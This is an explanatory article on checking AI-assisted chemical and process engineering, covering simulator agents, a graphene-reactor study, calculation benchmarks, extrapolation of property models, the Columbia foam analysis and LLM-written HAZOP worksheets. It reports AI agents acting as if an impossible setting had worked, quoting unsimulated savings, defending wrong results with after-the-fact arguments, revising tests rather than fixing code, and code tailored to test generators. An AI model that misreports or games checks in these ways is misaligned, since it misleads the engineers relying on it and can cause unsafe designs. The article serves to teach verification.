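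The summary also left out the heat that enters with the feed. The column takes in 8.77 MW at the bottom and gives up 18.85 MW at the top, so about 10 MW has to arrive with the feed. That is plausible, because much of this feed is already vapour at 80°C and 1 bar. But something upstream has to supply the heat to vaporise it, and the agent described the energy use as reasonable based on the 8.77 MW alone.

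Liang and colleagues found that the agent copied figures from the simulator accurately but was less reliable with figures it produced itself. Before the final run, it tried to set the distillate flow to 5 kg/s, although the feed held 6.4 kg/s of methanol. The software calculates the distillate flow and does not let users set it, but the agent continued as if the setting had worked. In another test, the agent wrote that using the hot bottom product to warm the feed would typically save 15–25% of the energy. It had not simulated this, and Liang and colleagues think 2–5% is more realistic. A reviewer can therefore trace each number in a summary to the simulator's output and treat any number not found there as a guess.

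The same habit would be worth teaching. Liang and colleagues cite classroom work by Tsai, Ong and Chen (2023), who see ChatGPT as a problem-solving tool that could strengthen students' critical thinking. The methanol summary would make a good exercise, since a student needs only the component balance to find the loss, but beginners may not think to calculate it. Liang and colleagues wrote the beginner's prompts themselves and did not test students. They worry that the agent's confident praise could lead inexperienced users to trust it blindly.

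### Counting the simulations that run

Other groups have tested larger numbers of designs. In *From Text to Simulation*, Tian, Du and colleagues (2026) built a system of four agents that turns a written description into a simulation and revises it after each failure. On their set of 1,000 descriptions, 80.3% of the designs converged, compared with 23.4% when GPT-4o wrote the input on its own. Three doctoral students in chemical engineering reached 100%, but took an average of about 2 hours 20 minutes per design, compared with about 15 minutes for the agents.

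However, convergence is a weak test of a design. Tian and colleagues show a flash drum that GPT-4o drew with a single outlet. A flash drum splits a partly boiled stream into vapour and liquid, so it needs two outlets. With only one, the total mass balance would still close, because everything that entered would leave by the same pipe, but the drum would separate nothing.

*CRAFTS* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the gap between a simulation that runs and one that matches the intended process. The researchers placed fixed software checks between the stages of their system and compared the resulting flowsheets with reference versions. The system completed every required stage for 75 of 82 requests (91.5%). On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the flowsheets scored 0.82 for units, 0.79 for streams and 0.78 for the connections between units. Even if the seven failures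 all scored zero, the 75 that ran would average only about 0.86 on connections.

Some of those differences may be harmless, because engineers can often arrange a process in more than one way. But the scores mean that a reviewer cannot infer from a successful run that the connections are right. Zhang and colleagues also report that 75 of the 82 cases needed at least one round of debugging, and that only 18.3% succeeded without the debugging stage.

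### What a converged simulation leaves untested

When a simulation converges, it has found flows, temperatures and compositions that satisfy the model's equations within a small tolerance. This rules out many arithmetic errors. If the property data are sound, it also rules out the ethanol column, because the solver would find no solution at 99.5%. Convergence doesn't show that the equations or inputs are right. In BASF's first example, the prompt stated that 80% of the diethylbenzene reacts in the second reactor. The design agent's balance and the simulation both used that figure, so their agreement is not an independent check on it.

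The model also contains only the substances that someone has listed. Suppose 1 kg/h of an unlisted impurity enters a recycle loop and can leave only through a purge, a small stream that operators draw off continuously. If the purge is 100 kg/h, the impurity builds up until it makes up 1% of the loop, at which point the purge removes it as fast as it arrives. BASF's modelling agent did add purges to its designs, which is good practice. But nobody can size a purge correctly without knowing which impurities the real feed contains and how much of them the process can tolerate.

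The BASF examples also leave out start-up, since they describe plants that are already running steadily. The modelling agent starts its simulation by treating the recycle as an outside feed with an estimated composition, and closes the loop later. A real pressure-swing plant has no recycled mixture on its first day, so its operators need a procedure for reaching steady operation, and perhaps a tank to hold off-specification product until they do.

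Upsets are missing for the same reason. In the AVEVA model, the condenser removes 18.85 MW without interruption. If the cooling water failed in a real column while the heating stayed on, vapour would keep rising without condensing, and the pressure would climb until a relief valve opened or someone shut off the heat. Neither the relief valve nor the shut-off appears in the stream table. An engineer could study the upset with a dynamic simulation, which follows changes over time, but would first have to think of the cooling failure.

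The stream table also doesn't show what the equipment is made of. The material matters because chloroform can break down and release hydrogen chloride, which forms a corrosive acid with any water present. The model doesn't include corrosion, and the chloroform was identified to BASF's design agent only as component B.

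## A reactor simulation that converged on the wrong physics

A flowsheet represents a reactor as a box with flows in and out. To design the reactor itself, engineers simulate the temperature, gas flow and chemistry at every point inside it, and someone has to choose the equations. A simulation built on a wrong equation can still converge and look convincing.

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) documents several errors of this kind. The lead researcher, who had studied electrical engineering but not fluid flow or heat transfer, used AI assistants to simulate a reactor that grows graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The reactor is a tube 60 cm long and 2.54 cm wide, at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. Argon, hydrogen and a little methane enter at 300 K (27°C) and flow over copper foil in a furnace at 1,273 K (1,000°C). The methane breaks down on the copper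 and deposits carbon, and the hydrogen etches some of it away.

The researcher worked in MOOSE, an open-source simulation package, with two assistants: GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) and Claude Opus 4.6. Each assistant worked in three ways:

- **Direct prompting.** One prompt asked for the whole simulation.
- **Staged work without literature.** The assistant built the model in six stages, from the temperature alone to the full chemistry, and had to pass a test after each stage.
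- **Staged work with literature.** The stages were the same, but the prompts included four instructions drawn from published research, such as which transport equation to use.

Direct prompting never produced a simulation that converged, so nobody could have mistaken the result for a working model. The staged work produced simulations that ran, but some were wrong. Chiang and He call a plausible, converged simulation of the wrong physics a "false summit", and an unchecked value that passes from one stage to the next "silent drift".

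### Methane that disappeared without reacting

The first false summit came from an equation that left out the density of the gas. Between the inlet and the furnace, the gas expands until its density is about a quarter of what it was. The same mass has to pass every point in the tube each second, so the gas also moves about four times faster. The methane carried past each point is proportional to

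density × velocity × methane's share of the mass

Until some methane reacts, this product must stay constant along the tube. Density times velocity is also constant, so methane's share cannot change.

Without the literature, both assistants chose a ready-made MOOSE component intended for gas of constant density. The component keeps the product of velocity and methane's share constant, so the share falls wherever the gas speeds up, and methane disappears from the calculation although nothing has consumed it.

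The size of the error depended on the rest of the model. With the faulty flow term, methane dipped by only about 0.7% near the copper foil. An attempt to suppress the dip effectively removed the flow term, and the model then showed a false methane loss of about 73% in the heated zone. Both patterns look like real chemistry because a reaction on hot copper would use up methane in the same places.

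The researcher can tell the two apart by switching off the reactions and running the simulation again. If methane still disappears, the transport equation is wrong. After the researcher switched to equations that include density, the difference between inlet and outlet fell below 0.01%. Chiang and He now recommend that figure as the limit. A limit of 1% would have missed the 0.7% dip.

### Graphene that grew 200 times too fast

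The second result that looked right but wasn't came up while Claude was working with the literature, after the transport equation was right. Graphene grows on bare copper, so growth should slow as the foil is covered. If θ is the covered fraction, the deposition rate needs a factor of (1 − θ), which halves the rate when half the foil is covered. Etching increases with θ, and coverage levels off when the two rates match, which happens at 95% in the corrected model.

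Claude's first version left out the (1 − θ) factor and the etching. The foil filled up, yet the methane level hardly changed. Claude attributed this to a low Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast the gas moves. When the number is low, the reaction uses only a small part of the methane flowing past.

The second version included the factor but had unit errors and used a fixed methane value instead of the local one. The third had an inverted density formula. Coverage reached 98.5% in half a second, about 200 times faster than Chiang and He expected. The simulation still converged, coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance closed almost perfectly. When the researcher questioned the speed, Claude defended it with the Damköhler argument. A second prompt produced a more detailed version of the argument, and a third produced a different framing, both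 with the same conclusion. The researcher found the errors only by checking the equations and code by hand.

The argument reasonably explained the steady methane level, but not why the foil would fill up in half a second. GPT also used it in a run where a bug had cut deposition to almost nothing. Since the same argument was used to explain both a reaction that was far too fast and one that was barely happening, it was no evidence that either model was right.

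A short calculation would have exposed the problem. The growth time is roughly the amount of carbon in a full layer divided by the rate at which carbon arrives. Chiang and He put it at around 100 seconds. The values they list for GPT's finished models give a longer time:

6.3 × 10⁻⁵ mol/m² ÷ 7.13 × 10⁻⁸ mol/m² per second ≈ 880 seconds

The error may therefore have been well over 200-fold, but half a second is far too short by either estimate. A laboratory that trusted the simulation and stopped after half a second would have covered less than 1% of the foil.

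The speed is better established than its cause. In their main text, Chiang and He attribute it to the inverted density formula, but in their appendix they describe the formula as reducing the reaction almost to zero.

### An inlet velocity four times too high

In GPT's work without the literature, the inlet velocity was 14.6 m/s when it should have been 3.45 m/s. The researcher could have checked it with a calculator. The gases enter at a total of 100.5 standard cubic centimetres per minute, or 1.675 per second. "Standard" means the volume they would fill at 0°C and atmospheric pressure, so the calculation has to convert that volume to the conditions in the tube:

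1. The pressure is 106.6 Pa instead of 101,325 Pa, so the gas takes up about 950 times the volume.
2. The temperature is 300 K instead of 273 K, which adds another 10%. The flow is now about 1,750 cm³ per second.
3. The tube's cross-section is 5.07 cm². Dividing the flow by this area gives 345 cm/s, or 3.45 m/s.

With 1,273 K in the second step, the answer is 14.6 m/s. GPT probably used the furnace temperature for gas that had not reached the furnace yet. The mistake is hard to see on a plot because 14.6 m/s is a realistic speed further down the tube.

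The error entered at the third stage and remained through thirteen more prompts. The test for that stage compared the velocity at the centre of the tube with that at the inlet, and their ratio is the same at any speed. The next two stages also relied on relative measures, such as the percentage of mass lost.

A larger error might have been easier to catch. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives the example of a simulation that should advance in steps of 2 femtoseconds. With 10-femtosecond steps it crashes, but with 3-femtosecond steps it finishes and gives the wrong thermodynamics.

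Ordinary code can do such conversions more reliably than a language model. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) tested this in *Reliability by Architecture*, using simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. When they gave the model documentation and examples, the share of inputs with a valid structure rose from 5 in 20 to 20 in 20. But all 20 simulations passed the full set of checks only when fixed rules prepared the whole input. Taverniers and colleagues also check separately whether a value is physically possible and whether it matches the request. A velocity of 14.6 m/s would pass the first check but fail the second.

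### Tests fixed before each stage

Chiang and He set a test for each stage before work on that stage began. For each test, the last column below lists an error it could miss.

| Stage | Test fixed in advance | Error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Temperature | 300 K at both ends, 1,273 K in the heated zone | Swapped axes, which GPT's model kept for three stages |
| 2. Methane transport | No depletion without reaction | An equation that fails only when moving gas expands |
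| 3. Gas flow | Centre velocity twice the inlet velocity, within 1% | Wrong inlet velocity |
| 4. Heat and flow together | Gas speeds up in line with its fall in density | Wrong inlet velocity |
| 5. Full transport, no reaction | Mass conserved within 1%, no methane depletion | Wrong inlet velocity |
| 6. Surface reaction | Coverage between 0 and 1, methane flux balance within 0.3%, Stage 5 result returns when the reaction is off | Coverage growing 200 times too fast |

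A test fixed in advance is more useful than an explanation because the result can fail the test. The assistant writes its explanation after seeing the result, and can usually find some physics that fits it. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed writers' ages, then explained their reasoning after learning the truth. DeepSeek V4 was the most likely to mention stereotyping, yet in blind sessions it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. Judging a writer's age is very different from engineering, but the result is another reason not to treat a good explanation as evidence of good judgement.

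Asking a model to explain its answer may help it reach a better one. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models taking a graduate economics exam were right about six percentage points more often when they had to explain their answers. The reviewer still has to check the answer by some means other than the explanation.

Many researchers don't compare the output of AI-written code with a known result. In the survey *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of the answers mentioned running the code and 16.2% mentioned looking at a plot, but only 7.5% mentioned such a comparison. All three errors in the graphene model could have passed the first two checks.

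It also matters who writes the tests. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), AI agents wrote engineering solvers and the tests for them. One solver passed its agent's tests but failed all six independent checks. In another case, the agent revised the tests but not the solver. The solver passed the new tests and failed three of five independent checks.

A model with access to the tests might also tailor its code to them. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an audit of five entries in a programming competition, four of which contained special code for the kinds of cases the test generator produced. Chiang and He put the acceptance test in the prompt and report no sign that the assistants exploited it, but a reviewer could easily withhold one or two tests.

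Tests written by people can also be wrong. The factor of two in Stage 3 is correct for a round tube, but Chiang and He's final models represent the tube as a flat slice, where fully developed flow is only 1.5 times as fast at the centre as on average.

The most serious gap was in Stage 6, because coverage that grew 200 times too fast met all the preset conditions. Chiang and He added the growth-time check afterwards. They now advise rejecting any result that saturates more than ten times faster than the hand estimate, whatever explanation the assistant gives. The limit is loose enough to work with rough estimates of the reaction rates.

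*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) also supports checking in stages. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 built structural and thermal models one verified step at a time. Of 134 rounds of correction, 117 dealt with a fault in the step where it arose. In 16 of 18 runs, the final answer was within 10% of the published value. One of the two failures gave a stress of the right size but the wrong sign, confusing tension with compression. Every check missed the error, as did an AI reviewer standing in for the engineer.

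### What the literature improved

The literature instructions reduced the number of prompts needed in the final stage from 23 to 2 for GPT (91%) and from 11 to 4 for Claude (64%). The literature summary mentioned that hydrogen etches graphene, but Claude's first version left the etching out because the point was not worded as a command.

With the literature, every stage also converged on the first attempt, yet Claude produced and defended the 200-fold error under these conditions. Chiang and He write that the instructions prevented all errors of geometry, missing physics and equation form in the stages they covered. But their own list of failures shows that, even with the literature, GPT left out the copper foil at one stage and Claude left the density out of the diffusion term.

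Some of the saving may be due to hindsight. One instruction named the transport equation that both assistants had got wrong when working without the literature. If the researcher wrote that instruction after those runs, a newcomer starting on a different reactor would not have the same advantage.

The study covers one reactor and one operator, who also classified the failures. GPT changed from version 5.4 to 5.5 partway through the final stage without literature, so the newer model may explain part of the difference between GPT's runs. Chiang and He describe GPT as more prone to silent drift and Claude as more prone to defending errors, but GPT defended wrong results in both of its staged conditions. The study provides too little evidence for choosing one assistant over the other.

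The corrected models also cannot predict how fast graphene will grow in the real reactor, because the team took the reaction rates from the literature or from the assistants and did not calibrate them against experiments. In GPT's case, they raised one constant 53-fold because the original value produced no visible deposition. The study is good evidence that errors like these can survive a careful process, but it cannot show how common they are.

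### A wider test: 420 heat-shield calculations

*TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) gives a better idea of how often models get engineering calculations wrong. It uses 420 problems from a graduate textbook on flight at more than five times the speed of sound, where a vehicle needs a heat shield. Engineers can solve these problems with formulas, without running a simulation. Underestimating the heating could lead them to make the shield too thin.

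The best model, GPT-5.2, came within 1% of the reference answer on 51.9% of the problems and within 10% on another 29.0%. On 9.3%, it was off by at least 50% or gave no valid answer. About half of that group were missing answers, which are much less dangerous because nobody can rely on them. About one in seven of the answers it gave was off by 10% or more. Newer models may do better.

Arithmetic was a small part of the problem. GPT-5.2 got 57.1% of answers within 1% with a calculator and 52.4% without one. The most common error Zheng and colleagues identified was choosing the wrong formula. GPT-5.2 scored 93 out of 100 on a well-known theory of surface pressure but only 12 on viscous interaction, a specialist topic with few published examples. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on the formulas that are hardest to find in an ordinary textbook.

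Zheng and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to justify their formula, state their assumptions and check that the answer was plausible. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for stating and justifying assumptions rose from 0.92 to 1.61 out of 2, but its score for choosing the right formula hardly changed, from 1.62 to 1.64. The prompt made the work easier to review, but the reviewer still had to know which formula was right.

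Most models gave an acceptable answer with poor or unclear reasoning on 11–14% of the problems. This estimate is rough because another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, graded the reasoning, and a human expert checked only 62 of its assessments. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked to prove a result about flight at very high speeds and reached the right conclusion using a theory that is valid only up to about Mach 3. Someone who checked only the conclusion would have accepted it, and might then have used the same theory to calculate the heating at Mach 20.

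## Predictions made outside the data a model was built on

A theory that is accurate up to Mach 3 can be badly wrong at Mach 20, and models fitted to data have the same weakness. Modelers adjust such a model until it matches the measurements. A close match shows that the model works under the measured conditions, but is weak evidence of how it will perform under other conditions.

### A reaction measured up to 400 K

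Reaction rates show how large the error can be. Molecules need a minimum energy to react, the activation energy, and more of them have it at higher temperatures. The rate is proportional to

e^(−E/RT)

where E is the activation energy, R is the gas constant (8.314 J per mole per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. If E is 100 kJ/mol, heating the mixture from 350 K (77°C) to 450 K (177°C) makes the reaction about 2,070 times faster.

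Suppose an engineer measures a reaction's rate at 300, 325, 350, 375 and 400 K and finds that it rises about 73-fold between 350 and 400 K. A fourth-degree polynomial can pass exactly through all five points, and at 387.5 K, between the two hottest measurements, it is only about 9% too high. At 450 K, however, it predicts a rate about 750 times that at 350 K, which is 64% too low. If the reaction gives off heat, a cooling system sized from this curve could remove little more than a third of the heat produced at 450 K.

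An engineer who knows the rate law would do much better. Plotting the logarithm of the rate against 1/T gives a straight line, which she can extend to 450 K. But the line is reliable only while the same reaction dominates. Suppose the mixture can also decompose, with an activation energy of 200 kJ/mol, and the decomposition runs at 1% of the main reaction's rate at 400 K. She could easily miss the decomposition among the measurement errors. At 450 K, the decomposition would run at about 28% of the main rate.

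### Testing whether a prediction is inside the domain

One common test of whether a new input is inside a model's applicability domain, the range where it is known to be accurate, uses leverage. This measures how far the input lies from the centre of the data. For a straight line fitted to n points,

leverage = 1/n + (distance from the mean)² / (sum of the squared distances of all the data points)

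The five temperatures have a mean of 350 K, and their squared distances from the mean add up to 6,250. The leverage is 1/5 + 50²/6,250 = 0.6 at 400 K and 1/5 + 100²/6,250 = 1.8 at 450 K. A common rule sets the warning limit at three times the number of fitted values divided by the number of data points. A straight line has two fitted values, its slope and its intercept, so the limit is 3 × 2/5 = 1.2.

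| Temperature | Leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 350 K | 0.2 | Inside the limit |
| 400 K | 0.6 | Inside the limit |
| 429 K | 1.2 | At the limit |
| 450 K | 1.8 | Outside the limit |

The choice of limit is a convention. The one used here allows predictions up to 29 K above the hottest measurement, where the example reaction runs more than seven times faster than at 400 K. By default, the drug-discovery website Way2Drug warns about any compound with leverage above the 99th percentile of the training data. With only five points, that rule would set the limit at about 0.6 and exclude anything hotter than 400 K.

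Leverage depends only on the inputs, so it can't show whether the model suits the data. A straight line fitted to the five reaction rates would give a negative rate at 300 K. At 350 K, where the leverage is lowest, its prediction would be about 17 times too high.

The test also misses a new mechanism when the temperature is within the range of the data. Traces of iron speed up the decomposition of hydrogen peroxide. If an engineer fitted a model to clean peroxide, with temperature as its only input, a contaminated batch at 350 K would still have a leverage of 0.2. Tests for molecules have a similar limitation. They usually measure how far a molecule's structure is from those in the training data, but molecules with very similar structures can behave very differently. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) notes that such distances measure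 how far the data have shifted, not how wrong the prediction is.

Regulators have asked for models to have a stated domain for more than twenty years. Chemists use structure-activity models to predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. Under the OECD (2004) principles, such a model intended for regulatory use should come with "a defined domain of applicability". According to the explanatory note, these models are limited in the structures, physical and chemical properties, and mechanisms of action they can handle. A distance test can cover the structures and properties, but someone who knows the chemistry has to judge the mechanism. The checklist in the OECD (2023) assessment framework keeps the requirement, and other credibility requirements for models go further when a wrong answer could do more harm.

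An engineer who finds a predicted property in an AI draft should look for the name of the model that produced it and that model's domain. If the draft gives neither, she cannot tell whether the prediction is an extrapolation.

### Molecules with unusual properties

In *BOOM*, Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when they extrapolate. They used ten properties of small molecules, including density, heat capacity and heat of formation, with values from quantum-chemical calculations. For each property, they estimated how common each value was and held out the molecules with the rarest values, mostly those at the extremes. They also held out a random sample of ordinary molecules for comparison.

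One study tested 15 models that predict the properties of molecules, covering more than 150 combinations of model and property. Even the best model's average error was three times as high on unusual molecules as on ordinary ones, and no model did well on all ten properties.

How much accuracy the models lost depended on the property and on how they represented molecules. For heat of formation, the average error of models that used three-dimensional structures roughly doubled, from 11.1 to 21.8. For models that used SMILES strings, it rose more than fourfold, from 22.9 to 99.7. Some models remained almost as accurate as usual on density and heat capacity. None did well on the four properties that depend most on how a molecule's electrons are arranged, such as the dipole moment.

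Most of the models that did badly made the same error. They placed the unusual molecules near the ends of the scale, but their predictions hardly went beyond the values in the training data, so extreme molecules looked more ordinary than they were. This could be dangerous in a safety analysis, because a compound with an unusually high heat of formation may release a lot of energy when it decomposes. Such an error is also much harder for a reviewer to notice than one made by a language-style model in the study, which wrote "00913" when the answer was 0.913.

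A reviewer also cannot count on a distance test to catch these molecules. Antoniuk and colleagues selected them for their property values, not their structures, so some may closely resemble molecules in the training data. Free software that rejects impossible structures would not catch them either, because they are valid molecules. They are unusual in the value that the engineer is asking the model to predict.

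A model's accuracy on ordinary molecules was a poor guide to its accuracy on unusual ones. Pretraining three of the models on large collections of molecules without property data reduced their average error on ordinary molecules by 12% to 35%, but made almost no difference to their error on unusual ones. A company that chooses a model by its published accuracy could easily pick one whose advantage disappears when the company starts looking for new compounds.

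Training on more relevant data helped more. When Antoniuk and colleagues added some of the extreme molecules to one model's training set, its predictions for other extreme molecules improved on seven of the eight properties they tried. Adding as little as 4% produced a sizeable gain. For a real compound, though, someone has to measure or calculate those extra values first.

### Whether the model's own uncertainty gives a warning

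Many models output an uncertainty with each prediction. In tests, this uncertainty sometimes rises when the model is extrapolating and sometimes doesn't, so a reviewer who concentrates on the least certain predictions may miss some extrapolations.

*Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes a test of whether a model is less certain about molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds (core ring frameworks). The score is the probability that the model is less certain about a randomly chosen unfamiliar molecule than about a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5. The model scored 0.603 on CDK2, a set of molecules aimed at one protein, and 0.445 on BACE, a set for another protein. The BACE score means the model tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar molecules in that set than about the familiar ones.

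The BACE training data contained families of similar molecules with very different potencies, so uncertainty about familiar molecules was reasonable. The unfamiliar molecules came from families with more consistent potencies. A different uncertainty measure, based on how much the prediction varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off, scored 0.675 on the same molecules. Whether the reviewer gets a warning can therefore depend on which measure is used.

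Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, found a similar pattern in a model that predicts lipophilicity, or how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water. They used conformal prediction, which sets the width of a model's error bars from its mistakes on molecules with known answers. Error bars set using molecules with familiar scaffolds were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, but did so for only 84.1% of molecules with new scaffolds.

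Setting the error bars using molecules with new scaffolds raised coverage to 90.4% and made the bars about 15% wider. This required measured values for 428 such molecules, which a company starting work on a new family of compounds would not have. In a second test, on predicting whether compounds enter the brain, coverage stayed above 90% with either method.

Srivastava and Kassetty also examined the lipophilicity predictions the model was least certain about. A laboratory that re-measured the least certain 10% would find large errors 1.65 times as often as one that chose molecules at random, so the uncertainty is worth using. But it would find the most novel molecules only 1.25 times as often. The uncertainty mainly reflected how much the measured values varied among similar training molecules, whereas the errors were more closely related to novelty. A reviewer should therefore check separately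 how novel each molecule is, even when the model's uncertainty is low.

Statistical corrections can help with some shifts in the data. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) describes how to adjust error bars when new compounds have a different mix of property values, for example when more of them dissolve poorly. The method gives more weight to known molecules whose values are expected to be common among the new compounds. In tests on solubility data, the adjusted error bars contained the true values more dependably, and the model did not need retraining. But reweighting known molecules cannot provide evidence about values more extreme than any of theirs.

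Research on solid materials gives similar reasons for caution. In *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 1,375 tasks with materials unlike the training data, and no model was best on every task. They proposed an uncertainty measure that combines the model's own estimate with the results of 50 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. In most tasks, this measure correlated more strongly with the real errors than the other measures did. An engineer would still need to test it on her own kind of material, because the best available measure may not be good enough for a safety decision.

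### Columbia: a warning that engineers explained away

On 16 January 2003, about 81 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a large piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers at Boeing used a model called Crater to estimate the damage. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

Crater was a short equation, not AI, and FlightGlobal described the program as essentially an Excel spreadsheet. But the engineers faced the same problem as someone who receives an AI prediction. They had to decide how far to rely on a model under conditions nobody had tested.

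According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), engineers on the Apollo programme developed the original equation in 1966 for impacts by tiny meteoroids, and others later adapted it to the shuttle's heat-protection tiles. The adapted equation calculates how deep debris will go into a tile from the debris's size, shape, density and speed and the tile's strength and density. NASA tested projectiles no larger than 3 cubic inches (about 50 cm³) because people did not believe that larger debris could ever hit the shuttle.

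The foam that hit Columbia had a volume of about 1,200 cubic inches (20 litres), which is 400 times larger. The engineers thought at the time that it might be 640 times larger. Most of the other inputs looked normal:

| Input | Range in which Crater was valid | Value used for Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Foam density (lb per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
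| Speed (feet per second) | Up to 810 | About 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |

The foam's diameter is three times the limit, which a simple range check reveals immediately. For a given shape and speed, the equation makes damage depth proportional to diameter, but nobody had tested whether that was true for foam of this size.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. Taken literally, this meant that the heat of re-entry could reach the aluminium underneath and burn through it. The engineers discounted the result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles, and because its equation left out the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the foam had probably not gone all the way through the tile.

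The engineers' argument about the tests was an extrapolation. Crater tended to overestimate the damage from 3 cubic inches of foam, but that was no evidence that it would do the same for 1,200. The equation did omit the denser layer, but the engineers had no test showing that this layer would stop a piece this large. According to the board, Crater's precision outside its validated limits is unknown.

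The engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used it only twice before, and he doubted whether it should be used for this piece of foam. Boeing had just moved the work from California to Houston. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that nobody asked for help from the more experienced California team, who might have warned against using Crater so far outside its limits.

The team reported the problem, but not prominently. They titled one slide "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", and only its last line gave the volumes, 1,920 cubic inches for the foam and 3 for the tests. They stressed the uncertainties in their 40-minute briefing on 24 January. An hour after it began, a manager summarized it for the mission's leaders in about three minutes. He mentioned a lot of uncertainty, but also said that the analysis showed no potential for a burn-through.

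The fatal damage was to the front edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon, so Crater's predictions about the tiles did not cover the actual accident. For the carbon, the team used a similar equation based on tests with small pieces of ice. It indicated that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and one of the team's impact scenarios had foam hitting the edge at 21 degrees. The team again discounted an alarming result by extrapolating from tests with much smaller debris, and judged that the foam would not break through at that angle because it is less dense than ice.

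Warwick reported that investigators later tested the real conditions by firing a 0.76 kg piece of foam at 237 metres per second into a panel from the front edge of a shuttle wing. The foam made a hole about 40 cm across.

The engineers erred by explaining away their models' alarming outputs rather than by trusting reassuring ones. They would not have been justified in believing Crater's exact figure either. When a model is used this far outside the data it was built on, engineers need evidence that doesn't depend on the model, and they need it urgently if lives are at risk.

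The team asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which might have shown the damage regardless of what Crater predicted. This was one of three such requests during the flight, and NASA took no pictures. A manager had told the team that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". To prove that need, the engineers had to show that the damage was dangerous, which they could not do without the pictures.

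## Hazard worksheets written by four language models

Columbia's engineers could at least compare the foam's size with the sizes NASA had tested. A hazard worksheet is mostly prose, so a reviewer has no such number to check, and fluent wording can hide a bad analysis. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, LLAMA and Gemini the same piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID) and prompt. The models wrote HAZOP worksheets without human help, and the researchers compared them with one prepared by experts.

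All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid. A scenario is the chain of events described in one row of the worksheet, from the cause through the deviation to the consequences. *AI in HAZOP*, an article by the engineering consultancy SynergenOG, describes a valid scenario as one whose causes and consequences are physically and operationally plausible.

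### How a wrong row can look right

The similarity score is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In the simplest version of the score, precision is the share of the draft's words that also appear in the reference text, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the draft.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The two rows below are invented. They describe a reactor that needs constant cooling because its reaction gives off heat.

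| | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | High temperature in reactor | Cooling water valve fails closed | Runaway reaction bursts the reactor | High-temperature trip closes the feed valve |
| Draft | High temperature in reactor | Cooling water valve fails open | Runaway reaction bursts the reactor | High-temperature trip opens the feed valve |

Eighteen of the 20 words match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 90%. But a cooling valve that fails open makes the reactor colder, so the cause in the draft cannot produce the deviation it is listed under, and the draft omits the failure that can. The safeguard is worse, because a plant that built the trip as the draft describes would feed more reactants into a reactor that was already running away. A score that compares words by the contexts they usually appear in might be even higher, because "open" and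 "closed" appear in very similar sentences.

A correct row can also get a low score. If a draft gave the cause as "coolant supply valve sticks shut", only one of its five words would match the expert's, although the meaning is the same. A high score mainly shows that a draft uses the vocabulary of a HAZOP, much of which would also appear in a worksheet for a different plant.

The validity figure is more useful, but it depends on how strict the judges are. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Diemert and Weber in which 64% of a model's hazard-analysis answers contained useful information. A row can be useful without being valid, for example if it lists an impossible cause that makes the engineer think of the real one.

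Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. At the validity rates in the study, about six to 13 of them would be valid. LLAMA was the cheapest, at 1.1 cents per worksheet, but the saving is tiny compared with the cost of review. A reviewer who costs $1,000 a day and spends 2.4 minutes on each of 34 rows costs about $170 per worksheet. A company should therefore choose the model whose rows need the least correction, even if it costs a hundred times as much to run as LLAMA.

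### Safeguards that depend on someone acting

Lee and colleagues also found that the safeguards in the models' worksheets relied heavily on procedures. A procedural safeguard needs a person to do something, such as follow a checklist or respond to an alarm. An engineered safeguard is a device, such as a relief valve or an automatic trip.

For the overheating reactor, a procedural safeguard might be "operator monitors the temperature and closes the feed valve". This works only if the operator notices the rise, believes the reading and closes the right valve before the reaction runs away. An automatic trip does the same job without relying on the operator.

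Suppose the cooling fails once every ten years. If operators respond correctly nine times in ten, the reactor runs away about once in 100 years. If the plant relies instead on a trip that works 99 times in 100, the reactor runs away about once in 1,000 years. A second procedure may not help much, because the same busy operator would probably have to carry it out.

Engineered safeguards are not always stronger, because people still have to test and maintain them. The independent switch at Buncefield was an engineered safeguard, and it failed because it had no padlock.

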